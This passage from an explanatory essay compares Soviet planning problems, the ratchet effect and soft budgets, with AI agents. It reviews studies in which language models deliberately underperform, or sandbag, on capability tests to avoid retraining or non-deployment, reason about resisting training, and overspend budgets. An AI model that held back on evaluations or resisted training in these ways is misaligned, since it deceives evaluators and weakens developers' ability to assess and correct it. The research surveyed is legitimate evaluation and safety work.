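The same reasoning applies to an adaptive curriculum, in which the training program chooses harder tasks as the model's success rate rises. This is planning from the achieved level, and developers do it because a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. Success now does lead to harder tasks later, but as long as each task is scored separately, those later tasks do not affect which behavior training strengthens now.

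Longer episodes can change this. If both days belong to one episode and the algorithm rewards the total, full effort on the first day earns 12 points and partial effort earns 16, so training would strengthen holding back even though the model had no preference for less work. A developer could create this problem by accident, for example by training an agent on a simulated week of work in which a simulated manager bases each day's quota on the previous day's output.

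A model might also hold back deliberately because it understands how training would change it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can reason about resisting training when they have enough information about it, but seldom act on that reasoning unprompted. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* argues that training makes deliberate underperformance much harder. If a model holds back in seven attempts out of eight, the eighth gets the best score, and training makes attempts like it more common.

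### Selection across training runs

A developer who chooses among several models can favour one that sacrifices present results for later ones, even if each model learns only from immediate scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with very simple learning programs, each with a single adjustable number. In every round, a learner chose whether to "cooperate" with its future self or "defect", with these rewards.

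| Choice in the last round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever happened in the last round, defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that always defects so averages −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Like partial effort in the support example, cooperating brings a small loss now and a larger gain later.

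Krueger and colleagues wanted learners that ignored the future, and ordinary training on immediate reward almost always produced them. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher when compared, so their copies spread and many learners ended up cooperating. The effect was stronger with more learners and more frequent comparisons.

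Cooperation appeared even when the program compared learners after every round, which left no time for a sacrifice to bring a benefit between comparisons. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is already receiving the benefit. The same correlation misled one standard learning method that used no selection. In three of five runs, that method kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

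To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner arrived next. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most of these tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

Suppose a developer trains several versions of the support agent, sets each one's targets from its own past results, and keeps the version with the best score on the second day. A version that held back scores 6 and one that worked fully scores −4, so the developer keeps the one that held back. Giving every version the same test would avoid this, because holding back would then only lower the score. The risk is greater when a company chooses among agents already in use by how reliably each meets its own quota. The 2020 experiment found that selection can have this effect, but its learners were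 too simple to show how often it happens with language models.

### Agents that keep their memory

Some AI agents now keep an account, a mailbox and a memory of past work, which makes them more like a director who expects to have the same job next year. Such an agent could read in its notes that clearing 60 requests on Monday had raised Tuesday's target to 60. This would change what it did on Tuesday only if its training had given it a tendency to protect its later results.

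Su's *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026) treats an agent's tendency to hold back as something the overseer can adjust. In Su's framework, an agent's discount factor δ, the weight it gives to the next period, depends on the continuity of its identity, meaning how far its future rewards depend on keeping the same memory, account and record. If the overseer resets the agent, δ falls to zero.

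The framework's main theorem concerns an agent that earns a bonus for each success the overseer verifies, and loses all future bonuses after a verified failure. Suppose hard work succeeds 90 percent of the time and costs the agent 3 points of effort, while slacking succeeds half the time and costs 0.5. The bonus is 10 points, and the overseer checks half of all results. The average gain from a period of hard work, *u*<sub>H</sub>, is then 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points, and the gain from slacking, *u*<sub>L</sub>, is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. According to the theorem, the agent will work hard if

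$$\delta \ge \frac{u_L-u_H}{u_L} = \frac{2-1.5}{2} = 0.25.$$

Working hard forever is worth 1.5/(1 − δ), while slacking once earns 2 points and nothing afterwards. The two are equal when δ is 0.25.

The proof assumes that slacking always ends the bonuses and hard work always preserves them, although either can succeed or fail in the model. With the numbers above, a verified failure follows hard work 5 percent of the time and slacking only 25 percent of the time. Under the contract, only a verified failure ends the bonuses, so the agent needs a δ of about 0.65 to keep working hard. Some weight on the future can sustain effort, as the theorem states, but the weight required can be much greater than the theorem implies.

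Su also writes that an agent with no future can't sustain high effort however large the bonus, but the theorem's formula contradicts this. With a bonus of 20 points, hard work earns 6 and slacking earns 4.5, so even an agent that the overseer reset every day would do better by working hard.

The framework assumes a link between continuity and the discount factor δ, which Su did not measure in a language model. In Su's simulation, δ was just a number in the program. Removing the scheme's reward for continuity changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1 percent, which Su attributes to the other incentives already being strong enough.

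Su also tested two real language models on 60 office tasks under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. The models succeeded on 90 percent of tasks without a threat and 86.7 percent when told that their bonus and continued employment depended on success, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing one retry after a failure raised the success rate to 100 percent. The experiment did not vary how long an agent kept its identity. It was also a weak test of the threat, because the models in three of the four groups solved every task with or without the threat.

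Su regards continuity as a way to get better work from an agent, since a good record brings it more resources and authority under the proposed scheme. But an agent that gives enough weight to the future to work hard for a larger budget also has a reason to hold back if good results would raise its quota. Su's scheme has no such ratchet. If an overseer added one, continuity might reduce the agent's effort.

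Some evidence suggests that language models will act on this kind of reasoning when given a financial goal. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies the hold-up problem, in which one party invests first and the other can then renegotiate to take part of the gain. Like the ratchet effect, it arises because someone can't make a binding promise. In a 2011 experiment with people, a renegotiable option contract raised the share of pairs with high investment from 41.5 to 67.2 percent. The same contract made no difference between two AI agents told to maximise profit, as economic theory predicts. It is unclear from the main games whether the agents worked out the answer from the payoffs or recalled it from the published literature.

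### When a model expects a high score to count against it

Most evidence that AI models can hold back comes from research on sandbagging, in which a high score leads to retraining, restrictions or a decision not to release the model. These consequences may be quite different from being given a harder task, but they also depend on the model's current results.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes two early demonstrations of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from 2024. In the study that introduced the term to AI research, Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to give wrong answers to questions whose correct answers might reveal dangerous information. The models did worse on those questions than they did under ordinary instructions. In the other study, Apollo Research gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, along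 with information that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

*ai sandbagging w inspect* later repeated the first demonstration with Claude Sonnet 5. Telling the model to underperform on dangerous topics barely changed its scores on two tests of common sense and general knowledge, whereas Claude 3 Opus, one of the models in the original study, had lost 4 and 7 percent on these tests. The newer model apparently limited its underperformance to the dangerous topics more precisely.

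Announcing the consequence alone has had much less effect. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) tested three older models on arithmetic, word problems, science questions and programming. In one version, the models read in a document that developers would remove some of their abilities if they scored low. In another, they read that this would happen if they scored above 50 percent. A model acting to preserve its abilities should have done much worse in the second version, but average accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Only Llama 3.3's fall in arithmetic, from 98.2 to 93.8 percent, was clearly too large to be chance.

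Accuracy fell steeply only after another AI model had rewritten the document over several rounds to make it more effective. Those results show how much a determined adversary can lower a model's accuracy, but they are poor evidence of what a model would do after reading an ordinary notice about its test.

Small models may fail to underperform even when told to. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested three small models in 24,000 trials on multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. When explicitly told to underperform, two of the models kept the same answers on 61 to 89 percent of the questions, depending on the subject. The third, Llama 3 8B, responded to the instruction, and its accuracy in psychology fell from 57.6 to 41.8 percent.

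The two models that mostly ignored the instruction to perform poorly could still avoid correct answers. When Cacioli asked them to choose the least likely option, their accuracy fell to between 2.4 and 12 percent. They seem to have had trouble turning a vague request for poor work into a specific way of answering. Larger models may have less trouble, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model can hold back strategically.

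### A model trained to believe the penalty

In *Propensities Please* (October 2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues tested how much a model's performance depends on whether it believes a high score will have consequences. They gave Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, a note with each question said it was part of a test for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would suggest the model could sabotage research. The model deliberately underperformed on 43 percent of the questions with the note and on no questions of the same kind without it.

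The researchers then trained the model on artificial documents written as if the claim about the test were true. After this training, the model underperformed on 96 percent of the questions with the note and still did not underperform on any without it.

The model's written reasoning suggests that the training mainly changed whether the model believed the note. The model doubted the note in about half of its attempts before the training and in almost none afterward. Even before the training, it underperformed about 95 percent of the time when it accepted the note, and almost always answered properly when it doubted the note.

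The researchers also told the model that its goal was to help as many users as possible, and that if it scored high on a dangerous-capability test, developers would change it so that it could no longer pursue that goal. They instructed it to underperform on such tests. The study therefore shows how readily a model will follow an instruction to underperform once it believes the threat, but not how often a model would underperform without being told to.

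Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that concealed misaligned goals without such instructions. They tested 13 models with publicly available weights in situations where a model could do something wrong to avoid a threat, such as being shut down. Most models either refused, citing honesty, or did the wrong thing even though they recognised the test. None showed signs of behaving well only to get past its overseers.

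### The objection that researchers asked for it

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare such research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to be forming sentences until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed the videos and found that the trainers had been unintentionally prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers have made a similar mistake. If models are told to underperform in one group of runs and to answer correctly in the other, the difference in performance shows only that models tend to follow instructions.

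They add that a threatening story can make an ordinary conflict between instructions look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver between them. A model given a research goal and a warning about high scores may be wavering in the same way, but people describe this as scheming.

Underperformance makes a capability test unreliable, whatever the cause. A developer who wanted a model to pass could instruct it to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would get a false result. But this concerns whether models can sandbag, not whether they tend to.

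The Apollo study offers some evidence about the tendency to hold back. It reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed even when researchers had given it no goal to protect, apparently because training had already given it the aim of being helpful. The model still had to read that a high score would bring a penalty, but nobody had told it to avoid the penalty.

Chaudhary tested the objection that the models were merely following instructions. The experiment used questions that two models had answered correctly with the harmless document and wrongly with the rewritten one, and replaced each model's reasoning from the rewritten version with its reasoning from the harmless version. In 99.3 percent of cases, the replaced reasoning had mentioned underperformance and the replacement restored the right answer. Chaudhary concludes that the models were not merely following instructions.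 The experiment shows that the answers depended on the reasoning, but a model obeying an instruction to do badly would also reason its way to a wrong answer, and replacing that reasoning would also restore the right one.

The later Kimi experiment comes closer to what the critics asked for. Its instructions were the same before and after the extra training, so they can't explain the rise from 43 to 96 percent, although they may explain why the model underperformed at all. The objection still applies strongly to claims about what models do in ordinary use. The critics argue that the question needs better experiments, not that scheming is impossible.

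### Harder work, values and harm

Soviet directors held back because exceeding the plan would make next year's plan harder. Most of the threats in the sandbagging experiments were different. The Kimi model was supposed to protect its goal of helping users, and the model in the Apollo study was supposed to protect its chance of being deployed. Neither faced a larger quota. Holding back for these reasons is strategic, like underperforming in an interview to avoid a transfer, but it is not a ratchet effect.

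The motives should also produce different behaviour. Suppose an agent clears 50 requests when it could clear 60. If it is avoiding a harder quota, it should clear all 60 when given a believable promise that tomorrow's target will stay at 40. If it is trying to avoid retraining, that promise would make no difference, but a promise not to retrain it might. An agent that thinks the requests will harm someone should hold back under either promise.

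Weak evidence suggests that models hold back to avoid harm. *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* compared answers to the same question about antidepressants from someone worried about an exam and someone planning to rob a bank. The person planning the robbery received less detailed advice, but each point was no less likely to be correct. The effects were small and inconsistent, and according to the study, something other than sandbagging may have caused them.

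Anthropic has reported more serious cases, in which models covertly undermined AI research when they objected to the purpose of the experiment. Nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid being given more work.

It is also unclear whether an AI agent has any reason to avoid harder work. A Soviet planner could take it for granted that a director would prefer an easier plan, but an AI agent doesn't get tired or lose free time. A higher target can still lower its score, use up its computing budget or make it fail more often. These effects change its behaviour only if its training or instructions give it a reason to avoid them.

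### A test that seems not to exist

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared the effort of AI agents whose next target depends on their current output with that of agents whose next target is fixed. Su's experiment varied wording and resources, and the sandbagging studies usually attach a single penalty to a single test.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give agents two rounds of support requests, much as Cardella and Depew gave students two rounds of charity mailings. They could tell some agents that the second target would depend on the first result, and others that it was already fixed. If the first group did less in the first round, researchers could repeat the test with agents whose memory they erased between rounds, and with agents that faced no consequences for missing the second target.

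The instructions would have to avoid any hint of holding back, or the result would face the same objection as the early sandbagging studies. An agent might also recognise the set-up from economics papers, so the researchers would need some versions in which the textbook answer was wrong. For example, if the second-round target fell after a good first round, an agent that understood the payoffs would have no reason to hold back, but one that had only recognised the set-up as a ratchet might do so anyway.

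## Soft budgets and rescue after overspending

Soviet planners could not credibly promise that a good year would not raise an enterprise's next target, and they had similar trouble promising to let a failing enterprise run out of money. An enterprise that spent more than it earned could usually count on credit from the state bank or a transfer from its ministry. In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai named this the soft budget constraint, after seeing it persist after a reform that should have ended it.

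### Loss-making firms in Hungary

In 1968 Hungary stopped giving its state firms compulsory output targets and told them to make a profit instead. Managers now had a financial interest in profit, but Kornai observed that firms that lost money year after year did not close. The state always bailed them out, and they behaved as though they expected it to. Kornai and Ágnes Matits later went through the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found little connection between a firm's profit before taxes and subsidies and its profit after them.

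János Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland gave the standard definition in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003). An organisation has a soft budget constraint if another organisation is ready to cover all or part of its deficit. If nobody will, the constraint is hard, and an organisation that keeps running a deficit has to cut back or close.

Kornai (1986) argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that the softness of a firm's budget depends on how likely the firm thinks it is that somebody else will pay for its overspending. The help can come as a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan on easy terms, so a government that abolishes subsidies may still leave budgets soft. According to Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, a single bailout is not enough to change how firms behave. Firms change their behavior when they come to expect rescue. A firm that overspends by mistake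 may be rescued, but it did not overspend because it expected help.

### Why anyone pays for the rescue

Kornai, Maskin and Roland list several motives for rescuing firms. A government may fear unemployment or unrest in a town with one big factory, or worry that the factory's failure will cause its suppliers to fail too. Some officials feel responsible for their firms as parents do for their children, which Kornai called paternalism. Others rescue firms in return for bribes. A supporter that has already put money into a firm may hope to get some of it back.

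Officials also protect their own reputations. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev argues that officials who supervise failing state firms keep them afloat and gamble on a recovery, because selling a firm would mean recognising the loss and admitting failure. Soviet leaders had a similar reason for refusing to lower an impossible plan.

Most of these motives are political, but the wish to recover money would affect even a lender that cared only about profit, and economists have built most of the theory on it. Because of this motive, a tougher or less sentimental government could still have the problem.

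### Prices that hardly matter

A firm with a soft budget is less sensitive to prices. Suppose the first tonne of steel is worth 99 forints to a firm, the second 98, and so on, because the firm puts the first tonnes to the best use. The firm buys until another tonne is worth no more than it expects to pay. If its director thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the state will cover the extra bill, a tonne priced at 60 forints costs the firm 6 forints on average.

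| Chance that the state pays | Tonnes bought at 60 forints | Tonnes bought at 80 forints | Price at which the firm buys only 50 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 50% | 70 | 60 | 100 |
| 90% | 94 | 92 | 500 |

When the price rises from 60 to 80 forints, the firm with a hard budget halves its purchases, while the one that is nearly sure of rescue cuts them by two tonnes. The softer budget also more than doubles demand at 60 forints. If the steel industry can supply only 50 tonnes per firm, every firm in the bottom row will get less steel than it wants.

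Kornai regarded this as a main cause of the chronic shortages in socialist economies. Firms asked for more materials, workers and investment than the economy could provide, and they added to the demand by hoarding in case deliveries were late. But soft budgets alone would not produce a shortage in this example, because at 500 forints the firm would buy only the 50 tonnes available. The state would also have to hold the price down, as socialist governments did. Letting the price rise would not have helped much either, since the state expected to pay nine tenths of the bill.

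### A slow project that nobody would have started

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explain why a funder interested only in profit would rescue a bad project. They think political motives matter too, but they regard soft budgets as normal, so a hard budget needs explaining.

In their model, a project is either quick or slow, and at first only its manager knows which. Suppose a quick project costs 10 million forints and returns 14 million after a year. A slow one has produced nothing by then, so the funder can see that it is slow. It needs another 10 million and will return 15 million after the second year. Continuing therefore reduces the funder's loss from the 10 million already spent to 5 million. The funder continues, although it would not have spent 20 million to get back 15 million had it known at the start that the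 project was slow.

The funder receives the return, but managers also care about the perks and better reputation they get from completing a project, worth 2 million in this example. If the funder stops a project halfway, the work of setting it up leaves them 1 million worse off.

| Gain or loss, millions of forints | Quick project | Slow project, stopped | Slow project, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
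| Funder | +4 | −10 | −5 |
| Manager | +2 | −1 | +2 |

A manager with a slow project would not apply for money if the funder were certain to stop it. The funder can threaten to stop all slow projects, but a manager who does the calculation above will ignore the threat. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants have quick projects and 20 have slow ones. The funder gains 320 million on the quick projects and loses 100 million on the slow ones. If it could commit to stopping slow projects after a year, the 20 managers with slow projects would not apply, and the funder would keep the full 320 million.

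If 50 of the 100 projects were slow, the funder would lose 50 million overall and would do better to fund no projects at all, even though the other 50 are good. The expectation of rescue can therefore keep good projects from getting money.

A planner who cares about the public interest does worse than a bank here. Suppose a completed slow project would return only 9 million. A bank would refuse to spend another 10 million on it, and managers with slow projects would know not to apply. A planner who also counted the manager's 2 million benefit would get 11 million of value for 10 million of spending, and would keep funding the project.

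### Why several funders may be tougher than one

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to spread the money among many funders, so that whoever starts a project can't afford to finish it. A second funder then has to provide the rest without knowing how well the first has supervised the work.

Suppose that a completed slow project either sells for 30 million or brings in nothing. It has an 80 percent chance of selling if the funder supervises it closely during the first year, and a 30 percent chance otherwise. Supervision costs the funder 9 million. A funder that will own the whole project gains by supervising, because average revenue rises from 9 to 24 million. Subtracting the cost of supervision leaves 15 million, the return in the earlier example.

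With two funders, the second wants an average of 10 million back for its 10 million. If it believes that the first has supervised the project, it asks for 12.5 million from a successful sale, since it will be paid only 80 percent of the time. That leaves 17.5 million for the first funder if the project sells. Supervision raises the chance of a sale by 50 percentage points, which is worth 8.75 million to the first funder but costs it 9 million, so it doesn't supervise. The second funder can work this out, and because the unsupervised project is worth only 9 million on average, it refuses to lend. The slow project would stop after a year, so its manager never applies.

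The budget has become hard because the funders are worse at supervising slow projects, but this discipline works only within limits. If an unsupervised project were worth 11 million, the second funder would lend and the slow projects would return. The threat of being stopped also would not deter managers who gained something even from a stopped project. Dewatripont and Maskin add that a rescue is also harder to agree on when more parties are involved.

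Dispersed funding also has a drawback. Some projects take two years because they are ambitious, and would return far more than the 20 million they need. Under small funders, a capable manager may have trouble getting the second 10 million for such a project, and will choose something quick and modest instead. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could help explain why British and American companies seemed more short-sighted than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on large banks. They offer no measurements, so the comparison only illustrates the model. A state that prints its own money is at the other extreme because it can always afford to finish what it has started.

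### Forgiving failure and punishing success

The ratchet effect and the soft budget constraint both arise because the planner cannot commit to its future decisions. In both cases, the planner learns something after the first period and makes the best use of it, but ends up worse off because the enterprise anticipated this.

| | Ratchet effect | Soft budget constraint |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner learns | The factory can produce more | The project will cost more |
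| What it does next | Raises the target | Pays the difference |
| How managers respond beforehand | Productive factories hold back | Managers with slow projects apply |
| Promise that would have helped | To be generous after success | To be harsh after failure |

A Soviet director could face both the ratchet effect and a soft budget. A superior might confiscate any savings and cover any losses, so the director had little reason to economise. Dewatripont and Maskin note that research on the ratchet had not explained why broken promises should be a particular problem in centralised systems. They argue that a central funder has both the money and the information to make it worthwhile to keep funding a project that has overspent.

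An agent has reason to hold back to avoid a harder target only if later periods matter to it. Overspending in the hope of rescue can benefit it within a single task, so even an AI agent that exists for only one job could in principle do it.

### What went wrong in 63 AI overruns

An AI agent's budget may be set in money, time or tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for. The overseer of a half-finished job is often in the position of Dewatripont and Maskin's funder. If an agent has spent $10 on a program that will be worth $15 when finished, and needs $10 more to finish it, the overseer should pay. This doesn't show whether agents overspend because they expect the extra money.

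The largest collection of cases shows no sign of it. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched public GitHub reports about software for building and coordinating agents, and confirmed 63 budget overruns between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries record related weaknesses, such as the lack of a spending limit that someone had requested. One typical failure is a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step at a few cents a time until the bill reaches thousands of dollars.

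About 12 of the 110 entries concern software with no spending limit. In 11 incidents, several sub-agents drew on one budget at the same time. Suppose $10 remains and three sub-agents are each about to make an $8 call. All three check the balance before any has recorded its spending, so each finds enough money, and together they spend $24.

None of these overruns required the agent to expect a rescue. A loop would keep running, and three sub-agents would keep spending against an out-of-date balance, whether or not the account owner meant to pay. On the catalogue's evidence, then, none of the overruns reflect an expectation of more funds. This finding is limited, because people who report software faults describe what the program did and would rarely have tested what the agent expected.

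The other counts should also be treated with caution. Two people who sorted the entries independently agreed well on which incidents were confirmed, but only moderately on their causes. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the collection can't show how common they are. It also leaves out software whose fault reports are private.

The catalogue contains a different incentive problem. The people who write the coordinating software decide whether to include a spending limit, but they lose little if they leave it out because whoever runs the agent pays the bill.

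A hard budget limit is far easier to impose on an AI agent than on a steelworks. In Khan's tests, a four-line counter kept a single agent within budget in all 30 runs. When sub-agents shared a budget carelessly, they exceeded it in all 30 runs, but three more careful methods of sharing always kept them within it. The counter has to refuse a call before the agent makes it, so it has to estimate the cost in advance. Khan's standard method set aside four to six times what calls actually cost. The method also can't guarantee the limit for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output does not cover.

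### Twenty-one runs that went on spending

Enforcing a limit in software does not make an agent plan within it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs that were much too big to do one item at a time, such as judging how well products matched shoppers' searches in 2.6 million cases. Each agent had 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with token types weighted by cost. It had to find a method that fit these limits, such as labelling a few thousand examples and training a small model on them, and then apply it to the whole job.

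Ten models each did three jobs twice. The software stopped 21 of the 60 runs when they reached the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. The agents could check their remaining tokens at any time and had been told that the run would end at the limit. GPT 5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight failures. In one of them, a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget shortly before the model started a script that made thousands of calls and used up the budget.

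Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated all 21 runs. The instructions still included the budget, but the software no longer stopped agents that exceeded it. The table shows the average of each model's two runs on a job, with the repeated runs replacing the stopped ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing on the detection job scores 0.5.

| Model and job | Score with the limit enforced | Score with the limit only stated |
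|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 |

Opus 5 did better on the detection job than when it judged documents one by one. An overseer who had seen that run hit its limit would have been right to extend it. But GPT 5.6 Sol still reached only about half its normal accuracy on the matching job. Across the benchmark, 47 of the 60 runs fell clearly short of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 48 before. Like a funder considering a rescue, an overseer can't easily tell in advance which agents will make good use of an extension.

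Part of the improvement may be luck. The researchers repeated only the runs that had badly overspent, and some of those would probably have gone better the second time even under the old limit.

The repeated runs also don't test whether agents respond to the hope of rescue, because the budget the agents read had not changed. To test that, researchers would have to tell one group that earlier agents had received a second allowance and another group that none had, then compare how carelessly the two groups spent. The original failures look more like poor planning, since even an agent confident of a second allowance had no good reason to use up the first without producing anything useful. Agents also tend to overestimate their chances of success, which may have contributed, because an agent that expects its script to work has less reason to keep some of its budget in reserve.

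### Hard and graduated penalties in training

Training can make a budget soft even if the agent doesn't expect to be rescued. If an agent earns the full reward for solving a task however much it spends, the limit stated in its instructions has no effect on its reward. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared this reward scheme with ten that took spending into account. They trained two small Qwen models on a simple game and on simulated tasks in which the agent wrote code to use everyday apps. The budget limited steps, tokens or calls to other programs, and the agent could see at every turn how much remained.

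Before this training, the larger model solved only 37 percent of tasks within a limit of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19 percent. Training on success alone helped, but agents still often exceeded the limit.

The table includes six of the ten budget rules, enough to show how the choice of penalty matters. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of tasks an agent solved within budget and the share solved under the best rule at that budget. A smaller gap is better.

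| Rule | What happens to an attempt that exceeds the budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The attempt stops at the limit | 7.56 |
| Gate | It continues, but earns nothing | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | It continues, and earns −1 | 6.00 |
| Linear-Mag | Its reward falls in a straight line as the excess grows | 14.01 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Its reward falls along an S-shaped curve as the excess grows | 3.82 |
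| Dual | It pays one penalty for going over and another for how far | 2.92 |

Stopping the agent at the limit (Trunc) did worse than letting it continue for no reward (Gate), even though Trunc looks like the strictest rule. Training makes the steps in low-scoring attempts less likely, and under Gate these include the steps the agent took after passing the limit. Under Trunc the agent never takes those steps, so training can't discourage them. But Lamb and colleagues note that Trunc takes less compute, since the agent doesn't run past the limit.

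Gate-Neg generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets most reliably when nothing stopped them from overspending, but those agents also seem to have given up too early. Suppose an agent near its limit has a 40 percent chance of finishing within budget if it continues, and will otherwise overspend. Finishing within budget scores 1 and stopping scores 0. Gate scores overspending as 0, so continuing is worth 0.4 on average and the agent should continue. Gate-Neg scores overspending as −1, so continuing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the agent should stop. Heavy penalties for shortfalls made Soviet directors choose cautious targets for the same reason.

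Linear-Mag, which penalizes small overruns least, did worst by a wide margin, while Sigmoid-Gate was most often the best rule at individual budgets. Both rules leave the reward unchanged up to the limit and reduce it gradually afterwards, so the shape and steepness of the penalty probably matter more than whether it is gradual.

The small differences at the top of the ranking may be chance, because the comparison used one random seed in each setting, and larger models could respond differently. The broader result is more secure. Agents trained under the better rules also kept closer to limits they had never seen in training, and to limits in a new set of personal-assistant tasks. A developer can therefore make an agent treat budgets as binding, which the Hungarian state failed to do with its firms, but the training has to actually penalize overspending. If the developer kept granting extra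 tokens during training and rewarded whatever the agent eventually produced, the agent would learn to ignore limits.

### An AI manager that said yes

Simulated penalties don't involve a person or another agent who can be persuaded to make an exception. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with help from the AI testing firm Andon Labs, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message.

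In the first phase, employees persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25 percent staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days. A shopkeeper's promise to stop giving discounts has the same weakness as a funder's threat to stop slow projects, since each new customer brings another reason to make an exception.

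For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report to the manager and get its approval for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half.

The manager was much less strict than those figures suggest. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight of every nine. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount would have. Some of the leniency had moved from discounts to refunds and credits, much as a state can replace subsidies with tax exemptions and cheap loans.

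The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. Anthropic had also introduced newer models and better tools, so it is unclear how much of the fall in discounts was due to the manager.

Project Vend only partly resembles a soft budget. The manager forgave customers' bills, but there is no sign that it gave Claudius, the shopkeeper, more money after an overspend or that Claudius took risks because it expected this. Instead, customers learned that asking worked. Sunk costs had little to do with the manager's leniency. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice, which is closer to Kornai's paternalism. The manager and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so the added supervision was no stricter. Anthropic got better results from making Claudius check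 costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

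## Ways to stop the ratchet, and whether they work on AI agents

Economists have proposed several remedies for the ratchet effect, each of which removes or weakens one of its five conditions. Most were designed for people who want money and can change jobs, and some work quite differently on AI agents.

### Promising to leave the target alone

The most direct remedy is for the planner to promise not to use good results against the enterprise. Soviet authorities came closest with the five-year terms of the 1971 bonus formula, but directors learned from the 1977 statute that those terms could change partway through a plan.

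Even if the planners had kept their promise, they would only have postponed the ratchet, because they needed a starting point for the next five-year plan. Suppose a director earns 100 kopecks for each tonne above the target, and values a ruble due in a year at 91 kopecks now. The table shows what one extra tonne, made in a single year, is worth to the director after allowing for its effect on later targets.

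| How planners set targets | Extra tonne in year 1, in kopecks | Extra tonne in year 5, in kopecks |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, from last year's output | 9 | 9 |
| Every five years, from output in the final year | 100 | −279 |
| Every five years, from average output over the five years | 48 | 24 |

If planners base targets only on the final year's output, an extra tonne that year raises the next five targets, so the director has a strong reason to hold back. Averaging output over all five years spreads this effect across them, so the director always gains from an extra tonne, but by less than the full bonus.

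An overseer of AI agents can write its promise into software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that credibly commits to erasing any private information it receives. Similarly, an orchestrator could check whether a sub-agent had cleared its 40 support requests, then delete the exact count before setting the next day's target. Gosplan's officials could hardly have erased their knowledge of a factory's output in this way. But binding commitments can backfire when the stakes are high, because they leave people no way to correct mistakes. Software that can't raise a target may also be unable to lower an impossible one, and impossible targets can lead to fraud, as in the Riazan affair.

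The software also binds only those who can't rewrite it. Developers usually can, and competition gives them a reason to. If a test shows that a model can handle 60 requests a day, a developer that keeps offering it as one that handles 40 will lose customers to rivals.

### Making promises to an AI system

Some researchers have asked whether people could make promises that an AI system would believe. They focus mainly on misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with their developers', but such a system would have much the same reason for secrecy as a factory director.

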